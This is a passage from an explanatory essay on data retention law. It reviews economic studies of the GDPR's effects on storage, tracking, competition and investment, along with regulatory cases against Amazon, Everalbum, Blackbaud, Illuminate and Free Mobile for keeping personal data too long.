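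The amount of data a company stores is also a poor measure of privacy. A shop could delete a year of security footage, cut its storage in half and still hold every customer's name, address and purchases. Another could delete a spreadsheet of its customers' medical conditions and save almost no space. MIT Sloan's article says that a regional parts maker holds different data from a national telecom company, so regulators might do better to target the most sensitive information.

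The study also cannot show that the GDPR's storage limitation rule caused the fall in stored data. The same law introduced security duties, a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches, stronger rights to have data erased, and fines of up to €20 million or 4% of global revenue, whichever is higher. The 1995 directive already contained the rule against keeping identifiable data longer than necessary, but few companies obeyed it. The main changes in 2018 were the higher cost of holding data and the greater risk of being caught holding it badly.

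That raises *L*, the company's own expected loss, in the keep-or-delete formula. The result therefore supports strict liability and security rules as much as it supports retention limits, since a law that made breaches very expensive might also have led companies to store less data.

Differences in enforcement within Europe could help separate these explanations, but the evidence is weak. Storage fell by 6.3 percentage points more in countries where companies regarded their regulator as relatively strict, but this difference could be due to chance. The strictness measure also comes from a 2008 survey, ten years before the GDPR took effect. Of the 1,730 public fines that Demirer and colleagues collected in May 2023, a quarter were under €2,000, and some were imposed on restaurants. Such fines might still frighten a small company that expects the maximum.

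### The largest companies, and the years since 2020

The sample leaves out the companies whose data worries people most. Google, Meta and Amazon operate in both Europe and the United States and run their own data centers, so a study of companies that rent storage on one continent would exclude them on both counts. Demirer and colleagues expect the effect on multinationals to be smaller than average, because the cost of data rose less for larger companies. This prediction extrapolates from larger domestic companies to global ones, which also have far more to gain from old data and far more lawyers.

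The French data protection authority, CNIL (2025), warns that most studies of the GDPR's economic impact cover online advertising and other digital businesses that depend on personal data, so applying their results to the whole economy would overstate the cost of compliance. Demirer and colleagues avoid much of this problem by including factories and ordinary service companies, although their €18.1 billion total reintroduces some of it.

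When the researchers extend the comparison past March 2020, the gap in storage reaches 34% after seven quarters and 37% after ten, in late 2020. The decline flattens over the last four quarters, so the effect seems to have settled between 35% and 40% by this measure. The researchers treat these figures cautiously because of the pandemic and because California's privacy law took effect in January 2020. That law could also have led American companies to store less, which would make the GDPR's effect look smaller than it was.

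The results end about two years before ChatGPT appeared. In 2019, companies were deciding whether old customer emails and support calls were worth the trouble of protecting, and few could have used those records to train a language model. If companies now see more value in such records, the GDPR may reduce storage by less than it did then.

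## What the GDPR did to online tracking, competition and investment

Cloud bills record the amount of data but not its source. Tracking on websites is easier to observe, because anyone can load a page and list the outside companies whose software runs on it. Economists have done this many times since 2018, so they know more about how the GDPR affected data collection on the web than about its effects anywhere else.

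A tracker is software that does a job for a website, such as showing ads or counting visitors, and also records what people do, often across many sites. The website usually gets it from an outside company, called a vendor. Many vendors recognize people with a third-party cookie, which is a cookie from a company other than the one whose site the person is visiting. Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024), in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, counted about 29 trackers on the average news site and 17 on the average site overall.

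The GDPR allows online tracking if there is a legal ground for it, and websites have mostly relied on consent or on what the regulation calls legitimate interest. Consent must be a clear act, so a box that the website has already ticked doesn't count. Legitimate interest lets a company use data without asking, as long as the person's interests don't outweigh its own. Some websites claimed legitimate interest for advertising cookies in the first years, but regulators came to reject it.

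### How far tracking fell, and for how long

Four other teams studied the same change. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022) used the records of a company that places ads on travel websites. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) counted the vendors that websites use. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) counted the requests that websites send to outside companies. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers?* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2022) counted third-party cookies on news sites.

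| Study | Sites | Time covered after May 2018 | Change | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues | Most major travel sites in 8 countries | 2 months | 12.5% fewer cookies, 10.7% fewer recorded searches | Yes, weakening slightly by July |
| Johnson and colleagues | Over 27,000 | To the end of 2018 | 15% fewer vendors after one week | Only for advertising vendors |
| Peukert and colleagues | 110,706 | 6 months | 7.9% less tracking on EU sites | Growth resumed, but third-party cookies stayed lower |
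| Lefrere and colleagues | 909 | 18 months | Sharp drop in third-party cookies | Back to the old level on EU sites |
| Miller and colleagues | 294 | 20 months | 14.8% fewer trackers than expected | Yes, but the total kept rising |

Everyone found a drop around May 2018. The disagreement is about what came next, and some of it comes from what each team compared.

The average European site had more trackers after the GDPR than before, but Miller and colleagues' results suggest that the increase was smaller than it would have been without the law. The average rose from 16.6 to 22.8 on European sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on sites outside the EU. If the gap between the groups had stayed at its pre-GDPR level of 7.3 trackers, European sites would have reached 26.7. They ended up with about four fewer than that, with a margin of error from about one fewer to seven fewer.

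That calculation assumes that both groups would otherwise have added the same number of trackers. If both had grown by the same percentage, European sites would have reached almost 35 trackers, and the law would have cut tracking by about a third. But Miller and colleagues find a smaller effect, about one tracker per site, when they use a larger sample of 29,735 sites. European sites probably did add trackers more slowly than others, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

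Lefrere and colleagues visited the news sites in their study 13 times between April 2018 and November 2019, each time from both a French and an American internet address. The number of third-party cookies on European sites began rising again about three months after the law took effect, but American sites continued to set far fewer cookies for European visitors than they had before.

In the later published version of their study, Lefrere and colleagues put more weight on the difference between the two continents, finding that EU sites reduced tracking at higher rates than American ones. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 version with a 27.4% reduction. The two descriptions don't have to conflict, because tracking on a European site can return to its original level and still be lower than on an American site if American tracking has grown.

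The rebound has several likely causes. Miller and colleagues suggest that vendors found ways to comply, that websites added consent tools, and that slow enforcement persuaded websites they were unlikely to face a penalty. The share of European sites in Lefrere and colleagues' sample that let visitors refuse tracking rose from about 17% before the GDPR to nearly 60% later. Once a website had a consent banner, it could bring back vendors it had hastily removed. HEC Paris, the business school where Miller works, reports that the number of trackers fell after the French regulator fined Google €50 million in 2019 and then rose again.

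The studies also disagree about advertising, the kind of tracking that worries people most. Johnson and colleagues found that the reduction lasted among advertising vendors after it had disappeared elsewhere. Miller and colleagues found no clear reduction in advertising trackers, but they did find reductions in analytics trackers, in services that help pages load, and in trackers whose owners both collect and share personal data (2.2 fewer per site). The difference in methods may explain this. Johnson and colleagues used an automated browser, while Miller and colleagues used reports from real people with a privacy tool installed, some of whom will have clicked "accept" and set off more ads.

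### Whether companies asked for less or people refused

Miller and colleagues count a tracker if even one user encounters it, so people who refuse tracking hardly affect their figures. They measured websites removing trackers or adding fewer. Johnson and colleagues likewise think the changes they saw in the vendor market came from websites' choices, not users' behavior.

Aridor and colleagues come closest to measuring how many people refuse cookies. The company they studied predicts whether a visitor will buy from the travel site they are on, and shows ads for rival travel agencies to people who probably won't. It can't see people who refuse its cookies. They compared Italy, Britain, France, Germany and Spain with the United States, Canada and Russia from April to July 2018, and found that cookies fell by 12.5%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 20%. The number of ad slots didn't change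 significantly, which suggests that the sites were still using the company as before and that refusals explain most of the fall.

The 12.5% figure counts cookies rather than people, so it may overstate how many people refused. Someone who searches three times and deletes their cookies after each search looks like three people, and all three disappear if they click "reject" instead. Aridor and colleagues found signs of this at a large site that had properly introduced a consent request, where the share of cookies with only one search dropped sharply. Some of the people who refused had already been avoiding tracking by deleting their cookies.

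Other websites never gave people a real choice, which moves the average in the opposite direction. In Aridor and colleagues' plots of two multinational travel sites, cookies fell clearly at the European branches of the site that asked for consent, but not at the site that ignored the rule. Research cited by Lefrere and colleagues found that about 90% of the websites it covered placed tracking cookies before visitors could refuse.

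Some websites did ask for less, but mostly where it cost them little. Lefrere and colleagues sorted 464 European news sites by their main response:

| Main response to the GDPR | European sites |
|---|---|
| Stopped tracking European visitors | 56 |
| Asked for consent | 190 |
| Turned away anyone who didn't accept tracking | 19 |
| Claimed legitimate interest or made no visible change | 199 |

The 56 sites that stopped tracking had used about an eighth as many third-party cookies as the sites that later asked for consent, and some had never used any. Among 445 American sites, 110 stopped tracking Europeans, who had made up about 4% of their visitors, and 45 blocked Europeans, who had made up 1% of theirs.

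The keep-or-delete formula would predict this. Sites gave up data that was worth little to them, and sites that relied on targeted advertising looked for a legal way to keep theirs. The GDPR made tracking conditional on permission, and most websites that depended on tracking either asked for permission or kept tracking without it.

### Google's share of the market

Johnson and colleagues found that the vendor market became 17% more concentrated in the week after the GDPR took effect, mostly because Facebook's and Google's relative shares rose. Peukert and colleagues found that Google gained market share while other vendors' shares fell or stayed the same.

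Google could gain market share while losing customers. For example, if 90 websites use a large vendor and 30 use a small one, the large vendor has 75% of the market. If five websites then drop the large vendor and ten drop the small one, the large vendor's share rises to 81%. Websites presumably thought a large vendor was more likely to comply with the law, or found it harder to replace.

The main reply is that the gain faded. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it persisted among advertising vendors. Lefrere and colleagues found that many vendors returned after several months. Miller and colleagues, who followed sites for the longest time, found that trackers from the largest providers fell by 2.4 per site while those from small providers barely changed, the opposite of what critics feared. Peukert and colleagues'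 data end after six months, so their study could have missed a reversal.

Google also has an advantage that vendor counts don't measure, because people who search on Google give it their data directly, without needing a third-party tracker. Aridor and colleagues worry that consent rules hurt companies like the one they studied, which depend on other companies' websites for data, while people feel they have little choice but to accept Google's terms. Peukert and colleagues found websites using fewer third-party cookies and more of their own, but Lefrere and colleagues saw no such shift at European news sites.

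### Apps and start-ups

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They estimate that consumers lose about a third of the benefit they would otherwise get from apps in the long run.

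Many of the apps that left can't have been much missed, since app stores are full of software that hardly anyone uses. Janßen and colleagues answer that nobody knows in advance which apps will succeed, so halving the number of new ones also means losing some that would have become popular. This argument works well for new apps but less well for old ones that had already failed to find users.

It is also hard to tell how much of the exit the GDPR caused. Almost any app in a global store can have European users, so there is no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare with, and the effect of a change in the store's own rules at about the same time would look the same in the data. Some exits are also an intended result of the law. If a flashlight app made its money by copying people's contacts and closed because it couldn't justify that, its users are better off, but the study counts the closure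 as a loss.

Jia, Jin and Wagman compared venture capital deals for start-ups in the EU with those in the United States. In a 2018 working paper, they reported 17.6% fewer deals a week in the EU after the GDPR took effect, and 39.6% less money in the average deal. They called these short-run effects. Investors may have been waiting, because in 2018 nobody knew how strictly regulators would read the law or how large the fines would be. In early data, an investor who postpones a deal for a year looks the same as one who has left Europe for good.

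Later data could partly settle this, because a short study may count delayed investment as lost. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reported that a study published by the NBER in June 2025 found fundamental changes in investment in European technology companies, which may have permanently weakened Europe's ability to compete. That would be evidence that temporary uncertainty isn't the whole explanation. But a longer comparison also includes the effects of other events, such as a pandemic and an AI boom centered on the United States, which could be wrongly attributed to the GDPR.

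Less investment isn't always bad for society. Lefrere and colleagues describe a model by the economists Lefouili and Toh in which a limit on using personal data can reduce investment and still leave people better off, if the product's quality doesn't depend heavily on the data. For example, many people would be happy if a start-up that only planned to sell location histories got no funding.

Some of the feared damage didn't happen. Zhuo and colleagues looked at agreements between internet networks to carry each other's traffic, which might have suffered if Europeans' data moved around less. They found that the GDPR had no short-term effect on the number or types of agreements between European networks and networks elsewhere. This is weak evidence about start-ups, though, because a network needs connections whatever the traffic contains.

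### Page views, revenue and profits

*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) used data from Adobe's website analytics service on 1,084 online companies. Page views by EU users and the companies' revenue from those users both fell by about 12% after the GDPR took effect.

These are the page views and revenue that Adobe *recorded*. If 100 people each buy a pair of shoes and 12 of them refuse analytics cookies, Adobe's records may show only 88 sales. The consent rule can therefore lower recorded revenue without lowering the shop's actual revenue. Some of the fall could still be real. Congiu and colleagues studied 5,000 websites and found that traffic to European sites fell relative to American ones. They thought this was because display ads and marketing emails had become less effective at bringing people in.

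Wang, Jiang and Yang studied a large American publisher with readers around the world and found that its ads lost a little value under the GDPR. *How GDPR Changed the Game for Display Advertising* (Fortin, 2025) describes the study, and Miller and colleagues report its results. People clicked on ads 2.1% less often, and revenue per click fell by 5.7%. Ads matched to the content of the page, such as hiking boots beside an article about the Alps, were a workable substitute for ads based on people's past behavior. The losses were small compared with Goldfarb and Tucker's earlier estimate that Europe's older e-privacy rules made ads 65% less effective, although the two studies measured different things.

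Advertisers on the travel sites paid more for each click. Clicks fell by about 13.5%, while the average bid rose gradually by about 12% over several weeks. The company's revenue may have fallen, but the margin of error runs from a drop of about a third to a rise of about 5%.

Aridor and colleagues' best explanation for the higher bids is that advertisers could measure results better. Suppose five people click on an ad and three of them buy, but one buyer blocks cookies, so the advertiser can't connect that purchase to the click. The advertiser sees two sales from five clicks, or 40%. If that buyer instead refuses tracking altogether and never sees the ad, the advertiser sees two sales from four clicks, or 50%, and bids more, even though the other four people behave the same as before.

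In the travel data, one person's refusal to be tracked makes the people who agreed easier to follow. The share of cookies that the company saw again four weeks later rose by about 8%, from 6 in 100. This is an externality, as in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, though there Ben exposes Ann by sharing his data. Whether it harms the people who agreed depends on what companies do with the information. They might like better ads, but a company could also use the information to charge them higher prices.

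Consent requests that meet the GDPR's standard can also increase sales. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid ran an experiment with a European telecommunications company and found that more customers agreed to share data when the company used such requests. According to Miller and colleagues' summary, targeted marketing became 16.1% more effective and sales rose by 3.7%. Telecom customers may trust a company they already have a contract with more than a vendor they have never heard of.

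Industry groups had warned that less tracking would mean less free content. In 2013, Deloitte forecast that the GDPR would cost 2.8 million jobs and €173 billion. Lefrere and colleagues looked for harm to news sites and found only a small reduction in the pages each visitor viewed. European sites published as many new articles as American ones, got similar engagement on Facebook and were no more likely to close or put their articles behind a paywall. But many of these sites had gone back to tracking, so the result is better evidence of how well they adapted than of whether they could have managed with less data.

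Frey and Presidente produced the broadest estimate of the GDPR's cost to companies. In a 2022 working paper, they compared companies around the world that were more and less exposed to European markets, and reported that the GDPR had reduced exposed companies' profits by 8% and their sales by 2%. Large technology companies were barely affected, while small ones lost almost twice the average.

A small rise in costs can cause a much larger percentage fall in profit, because profit is a small part of most companies' revenue. Demirer and colleagues estimated from cloud bills that costs rose by 0.1% to 0.6%. At the top of that range, a company with a 10% profit margin would lose between 5% and 6% of its profit. Fixed costs such as legal advice and new software, which the cloud estimate leaves out, could account for some of the difference between that and the 8% loss. Some of those costs were one-time,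 so the loss in the first years may overstate the permanent one.

Like the cloud study, these studies don't measure the value of privacy, so their estimates show only how large the benefits would need to be to outweigh the costs. The closest they come is evidence that people wanted some privacy: a noticeable share refused tracking when a website made it easy. Aridor and colleagues call these people clear winners.

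### What this implies for a retention limit

None of these studies measured how long companies kept data, and like the cloud study, they can't separate the effects of the storage limitation rule from those of the GDPR's other rules. Most of the mechanisms the researchers identify, such as people clicking "reject" and websites dropping vendors they couldn't vouch for, operate when a company collects data. The lost apps, page views and venture deals therefore shouldn't all be attributed to the deletion of old records.

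Consent requirements and retention limits can have opposite effects on the data a company holds. After the GDPR, the travel company saw fewer people but could follow the rest for longer. A rule that deleted every cookie's history after two weeks would leave the company with as many people as before but only a short record of each. A lawmaker who wants shorter histories won't necessarily get them by requiring consent.

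The travel data offers some indirect evidence that losing old records would do little harm to predictions. The company recorded 10.7% fewer searches after the GDPR, yet its algorithm was no worse at telling buyers from non-buyers. The company trained that algorithm on a moving window of recent data, so a retention limit longer than the window would not affect these predictions. The researchers had only a few weeks of data from the subset of sites that reported purchases, so they could have missed a small loss in accuracy.

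The closest estimate of what a retention limit would cost is a forecast by Miller and Skiera, who calculated that proposed limits on cookie lifetimes could cut advertising revenue by up to €904 million a year. Such limits restrict how long a vendor can keep adding to one person's history, but don't make the vendor delete what it has already gathered. The forecast suggests that long histories are worth significant money to advertisers, even if they add little to a travel site's predictions, and that companies would resist a short limit on them.

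A fixed period might also avoid some of the problems that followed the GDPR. Investors and small companies had trouble partly because it was unclear what the law required, and "delete after 12 months" is much easier to understand and budget for than "no longer than necessary". A fixed period might also favor Google less than a consent rule, because it would apply to Google's own records as well as to data that small vendors gather on other companies' sites. But small companies would have a fair complaint. Klein and colleagues' search experiments suggest that a company with few users needs more time to collect enough data on rare requests, so the same 12 months would leave a small rival with gaps in its data that Google wouldn't have.

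## What investigations and audits found inside companies

Regulators can demand documents and inspect systems, so they sometimes see what a company holds in its databases, unlike economists who study cloud bills and website trackers. Regulators' case files describe particular recordings, photos and contracts, how long a company kept them and sometimes why.

### Children's recordings on Amazon's Alexa

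In May 2023 the US Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, sued Amazon over Alexa, the voice assistant in its Echo speakers, and announced a settlement the same day. The department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) sets out the government's case.

When someone says the wake word, Alexa saves an audio recording of the request and a written transcript. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, each linked to a parent's profile and containing the child's name, birth date and gender. According to the government, Amazon's default settings kept children's recordings and transcripts forever, even when a child hadn't used the profile for years.

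The government said Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings longer than "reasonably necessary," the limit in COPPA, the children's privacy law. Amazon said it kept them to respond to children's commands, let parents review old recordings, and improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that Amazon needs a recording for only a few seconds to respond to a request, and that neither of the other purposes required keeping recordings forever.

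The government gave no argument for its reply about speech recognition, which matters most for AI. Children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', so the government called the recordings a "valuable data bank" for training Alexa to understand children. Old recordings may also stay useful for longer than old search logs, since six-year-olds in 2018 presumably sounded much like six-year-olds in 2023. The government didn't say how long Amazon could lawfully have kept recordings for training, and because the case settled, no judge had to decide.

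Amazon had told Congress that it kept the recordings for parents to review until the parents deleted them. The Intercept (2019) reported on a complaint by advocacy groups, who quoted this reply to a congressional inquiry. Amazon doesn't mention training in the quoted reply.

The government alleged that until mid-2019, Amazon kept the transcript of a recording after a parent deleted the audio, and went on using transcripts to improve its products. The parent could no longer see the transcript or play the recording, and so had no reason to suspect that a copy remained.

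Amazon had a similar problem with location data from the Alexa app. In February 2018 it discovered that copies remained in secondary storage after users had asked for the data to be deleted. It recorded the problem as fixed that October, found out in April 2019 that it wasn't, and was still discovering new deletion errors in early 2022. Some of this looks like ordinary engineering trouble, which fits Tucker's point that proper deletion takes resources, time and care. But Amazon also benefited from the errors, because its employees regularly used the leftover data to improve Alexa.

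In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information, Amazon let users choose to have recordings deleted automatically after three or 18 months. By default, it still kept them forever. This voluntary limit was weak because Amazon introduced it while under investigation and users had to switch it on.

The settlement required Amazon to pay $25 million and delete children's inactive Alexa accounts. It also banned Amazon from creating or improving any data product with voice and location data that people had asked it to delete, according to the FTC. The government put Amazon's annual revenue at more than $380 billion, so the penalty equaled about 35 minutes of revenue. It came to $31 for each child with a profile.

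The ban applies only to data that someone has asked Amazon to delete. It doesn't stop Amazon from training on other children's recordings, although COPPA still limits how long Amazon can keep them. The FTC's list of the order's main terms doesn't include a requirement to destroy the algorithms Amazon had already trained. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya wrote that "machine learning is no excuse to break the law," as quoted in EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids Privacy Violations* (2023).

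These remain allegations because the two sides settled before trial. The FTC needs only a "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law to authorize a complaint, and a company may settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more. Some of the allegations are stronger than others. Anyone with an Alexa account could check the default setting, and the government said its description of the location errors came from Amazon's own determinations. The claim that keeping data "forever" was longer than reasonably necessary is a legal judgment, which Amazon never had to contest at trial.

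### Four more companies that kept too much

The table compares the Alexa case with four others. The second and fourth columns list allegations in the Amazon, Everalbum and Blackbaud rows, and regulators' findings in the other two.

| Company | What it kept | Why | Rule | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2023 | Children's recordings and transcripts, forever by default | To respond to commands, let parents review recordings and improve Alexa | COPPA; the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices | $25 million; deletion of inactive child accounts; no training on data that users asked it to delete |
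| Everalbum, a photo storage app, 2021 | Photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts | No reason reported; it had promised to delete them | The FTC Act | Deletion of the photos, some face data and the algorithms trained on users' photos |
| Blackbaud, which sells software to nonprofits, 2024 | Personal data held for its clients, including former clients | No reason reported; its own policies called for deletion | The FTC Act | Deletion of unneeded data; a retention schedule |
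| Illuminate Education, which sells software to schools, 2025 | Student records from at least three New York school districts after their contracts ended | No reason reported; it had no deletion policy | New York's education and consumer protection laws | $5.1 million to three states; in New York, deletion within 90 days of a contract's end and a yearly audit |
| Free Mobile, a French phone company, 2026 | Data on over 15 million contracts that had ended more than five years earlier | It had not finished building its deletion system | The GDPR's storage limitation rule | €27 million, which also covered other breaches; deletion within six months |

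Amazon and Everalbum used people's data to train algorithms. The case files for the other three companies contain no mention of such use and no sign that the companies were saving old records for a future algorithm. These companies seem just not to have deleted the records.

### Everalbum and the order to destroy its algorithms

Everalbum's app, Ever, stored and organized people's photos. The FTC alleged that between 2017 and 2019 the company extracted millions of faces from those photos, combined them with faces from public datasets, and used the results to develop face recognition services that it sold to businesses. The FTC also alleged that the company told at least some users that deactivating their accounts would permanently delete their photos, but that it deleted none of those photos until at least October 2019.

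In May 2018, the month the GDPR became enforceable, Everalbum began letting users in the EU, Illinois, Texas and Washington State choose whether to turn on face recognition. Everyone else had it on and could not turn it off until April 2019. Illinois already had its biometric privacy law. Like Meta with its chat-based ads, Everalbum seems to have offered more protection where the law gave it a reason to. But the choice covered collecting and using face data, while the alleged failure to delete photos affected users everywhere.

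The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of people who had left and any face recognition algorithm it had developed with users' photos. Unlike a retention limit, this kind of order, called a model deletion order, makes a company destroy algorithms trained on data it unlawfully obtained or kept. The Harvard law journal's JOLT Digest reported that Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the requirement an "important course correction" from earlier settlements.

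An order to delete an algorithm is a good deterrent only if regulators catch most offenders. Suppose a company trains an algorithm worth $10 million on photos it should have deleted, and has a 10% chance of getting caught. If the only penalty is losing the algorithm, the company still expects to gain $9 million. Regulators would have to add a $90 million fine to reduce the expected gain to zero. If they caught half of all offenders, a $10 million fine would be enough. The FTC's list of settlement terms for Everalbum includes no fine, though the company could have owed up to $43,280 for each later violation of the order.

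Someone also has to check that the algorithms are gone. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC promised to publish the compliance report that Everalbum owed it after a year. Outsiders could then read what Everalbum said it had destroyed, but they would be relying on the company's word.

### Data that nobody got around to deleting

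Blackbaud stored personal data for nonprofits, healthcare organizations and others. In early 2020 a hacker got into its systems and went unnoticed for three months. The FTC alleged that the stolen data included Social Security and bank account numbers, and that Blackbaud had kept data far longer than necessary. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, Blackbaud broke its own policies by keeping some data for years too long, including data on former and prospective customers. When the hacker threatened to expose the data, Blackbaud agreed to pay 24 bitcoins, then worth about $250,000. The FTC said Blackbaud never verified that the hacker had deleted the data.

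No federal law sets a retention period for the kind of data Blackbaud kept. The FTC argued that keeping it was an unfair practice in itself, a claim Perkins Coie describes as novel. A practice is unfair in this sense if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. This is close to applying the keep-or-delete test to society as a whole, except that the company's private gain counts only if it also helps consumers or competition. In May 2024, the FTC finalized an order requiring Blackbaud to delete data it no longer needs and draw up a retention schedule (FTC, 2024).

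So American regulators can sometimes act against needless retention without a specific legal limit, and opponents of new limits can reasonably point to this. But the FTC decided what was too long for Blackbaud only after the breach, and other companies have to guess how its reasoning applies to them.

Illuminate's case is harder to reconcile with the view that contracts are enough. The company's software tracks attendance, grades and behavior, and its databases included disability and disciplinary records. The New York Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the state's findings, which Illuminate neither admitted nor denied. Contracts with New York districts required Illuminate to return or destroy confidential information when the contracts ended, but it didn't do so for at least three districts. It had no policy on deleting student data.

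Illuminate had also signed the Student Privacy Pledge, a public list of commitments, in 2016 and promoted its signature to parents and teachers. It remained a signatory until August 2022, months after hackers used a long-departed employee's access key to copy hundreds of unencrypted database backups. Schools can negotiate terms, as businesses that buy chatbot services do, but a deletion clause does little if the customer can't check whether the supplier has followed it.

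The settlements with three states cost Illuminate $5.1 million. Based on the figures in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Enters into Settlement in First Action* (2025), New York received $1.7 million for 1.7 million affected students, or $1 each. California received a little over $1 per student and Connecticut about $5. These payments are penalties, not compensation, and Illuminate had other costs from the breach, but a penalty of $1 per student won't lead many companies to change their practices.

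New York treated the missing deletion policy as one of six failings, and the laws it cited deal mainly with security, prompt notice of a breach and deception. Under the agreement, Illuminate must offer New York schools new contracts that provide for deletion within 90 days of the contract's end, with another 90 days for backups. Schools can agree to waive this, so the period is closer to a default than a fixed limit. The FTC finalized its own settlement with Illuminate in June 2026, ordering the company to limit the data it collects and keeps, and to publish a schedule with a set time for deletion. A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq noted that the FTC's proposed order carried no financial penalty and said it read like a "compliance refresher."

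### Free Mobile and the limits of the GDPR

The French case is the most direct test of a legal retention limit, because the GDPR's storage limitation rule applied to Free Mobile throughout. In October 2024 an attacker accessed data on 24 million subscriber contracts at Free Mobile and its sister company Free, including some customers' bank account numbers. After more than 2,500 complaints, the French data protection authority, CNIL, inspected both companies. It fined Free Mobile €27 million and Free €15 million, according to its *Data breach* (2026).

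Both companies had weak security and had told customers too little about the breach. Only Free Mobile had also broken the storage rule. That violation alone doesn't explain the €12 million difference between the fines, because CNIL also considered each company's finances and the number of people affected.

French accounting obligations justified keeping some records for ten years, but Free Mobile hadn't separated those records from the rest. Bossi Malafosse (2026), in *CNIL Sanctions Free Mobile And Free For Various Breaches Of The GDPR*, reports that the company still held records from three million contracts that had ended more than ten years earlier, which the accounting rule didn't justify. During the proceedings, the company began sorting its data and deleted some of it. CNIL gave it six months to finish.

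This evidence is firmer than the American allegations because CNIL inspected the company and formally decided that it had broken the rule. It also shows that a legal limit can achieve little by itself. The GDPR had been enforceable for more than six years when the attacker got in, and Free Mobile still had no working way to delete old subscribers' data. The fall in cloud storage that Demirer and colleagues measured suggests that the law affects the typical company, but a large company could still ignore the storage rule for years without anyone noticing.

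Cases like these suggest a change to the keep-or-delete formula, which left out the cost of deletion. Call that cost *D*. It includes finding every copy, working out which records the law requires the company to keep, and building software to remove the rest. A company will then keep its data if

*V* + *D* > *S* + *L*

A company will keep even data with no future value (*V* = 0) if deleting it costs more than storing it and risking a breach. For example, if sorting old contracts would cost €3 million and the company expects to lose €1 million by keeping them, it will keep them. Because it can put off the work every year, it may never do it.

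Neglect explains the archives at these three companies just as well as hopes about future algorithms, which are the usual basis for arguing that a law is needed. If neglect is the reason, a legal limit should cost less, because the company pays *D* but loses nothing it values. Later deletions are also cheaper once a company has deletion software. But a law only overcomes neglect if the company expects somebody to check, and Free Mobile apparently didn't.

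### Why case files exaggerate and miss things

Regulators don't choose which companies to investigate at random. Hacks drew attention to Blackbaud, Illuminate and Free Mobile, and advocacy groups complained about Alexa four years before the government sued Amazon.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies hoard old data, and hackers break into a tenth of the hoarders and a tenth of the rest, or 30 and 70 companies. A breach at a hoarder exposes more people, so suppose a regulator brings cases against half of the breached hoarders and a tenth of the other breached companies. That makes 15 cases against hoarders and 7 against others. Someone who read only the case files would think that about two thirds of companies hoard data, when the true share is 30%.

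Most offenders also never appear in the files. In this example, 270 of the 300 hoarders never suffer a breach, so nobody looks at their databases. The number of cases is therefore very weak evidence that many companies break the rules, or that few do.

The Illuminate case alone shows that a contract to delete data doesn't guarantee deletion, and the Free Mobile case shows that a law requiring deletion doesn't either. Estimating what is typical requires a sample of companies that weren't chosen because something had gone wrong.

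### What nine companies told the FTC

The FTC came closer to such a sample in December 2020, when it ordered nine large companies to answer the same questions about their social media and video services. They were Amazon (for its streaming service Twitch), ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Discord, Facebook, Reddit, Snap, Twitter, WhatsApp and YouTube. The answers cover 2019 and 2020. FTC staff published the results in *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024).

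The law bars the FTC from publishing companies' confidential business information, so its staff described the answers in words such as "most" and "a few" and didn't say which company did what.

| Practice | How many of the nine companies |
|---|---|
| Said they followed data minimization principles | All |
| Reported a specific written policy that included those principles | A minority |
| Said they had written policies on keeping and deleting data | A majority |
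| Produced written policies devoted to that subject | About half of that majority |
| Automatically deleted inactive accounts | A few |
| Had a procedure for deleting an account on request | All |
| Erased everything a user had submitted when asked | None |
| Gave Americans the same protections as Europeans under the GDPR | A few |

Only about three or four of the nine companies could produce a proper written retention policy. The others sent privacy policies or guidelines for dealing with the police. Some companies kept data for as long as they had a business purpose for it, which the staff noted can mean forever. A few kept certain data for research and development.

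Companies often deleted less than a user would expect. Several removed identifying details and kept the rest, and even those that erased data left some of it, such as public posts. Most waited 14 to 90 days before acting on a request, partly so that people could change their minds. Some also kept data for their own business purposes after a deletion request. Companies that collected data from children didn't necessarily adopt stricter rules, despite COPPA.

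All nine companies operated in both Europe and the United States, so the last row compares the same companies under different laws. Only a few gave Americans everything they gave Europeans, which suggests that most did some things only because European law required it. All nine did let Americans see the data collected about them, and most let Americans delete it, but very few let them correct it. These rights take effect only when a person uses them, so they are weak evidence about how long companies keep data when nobody asks.

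Samuel Levine, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, concluded in the preface that self-regulation "has been a failure." The staff's findings were more mixed. They noted in a footnote that some companies appeared to limit collection to what their service needed, while others seemed willing to collect any data for which they could name a business purpose. A few of the nine companies made no money from advertising. Under the keep-or-delete formula, these would be the ones that limited collection, but the results are anonymous, so this can't be checked. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), all the commissioners voted to publish the report, but two wrote dissenting statements expressing concern that it put the FTC on the pro-regulation side of the debate over AI.

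The study's answers also predate ChatGPT, so they don't show how companies now value old posts and messages for training. They are mostly the companies' own descriptions of their practices, and Levine complained that many were incomplete and seemed carefully worded to avoid revealing much. Companies probably don't hide their best practices from a regulator, so their actual practices may be worse than the table shows.

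### Testing whether a company really deletes

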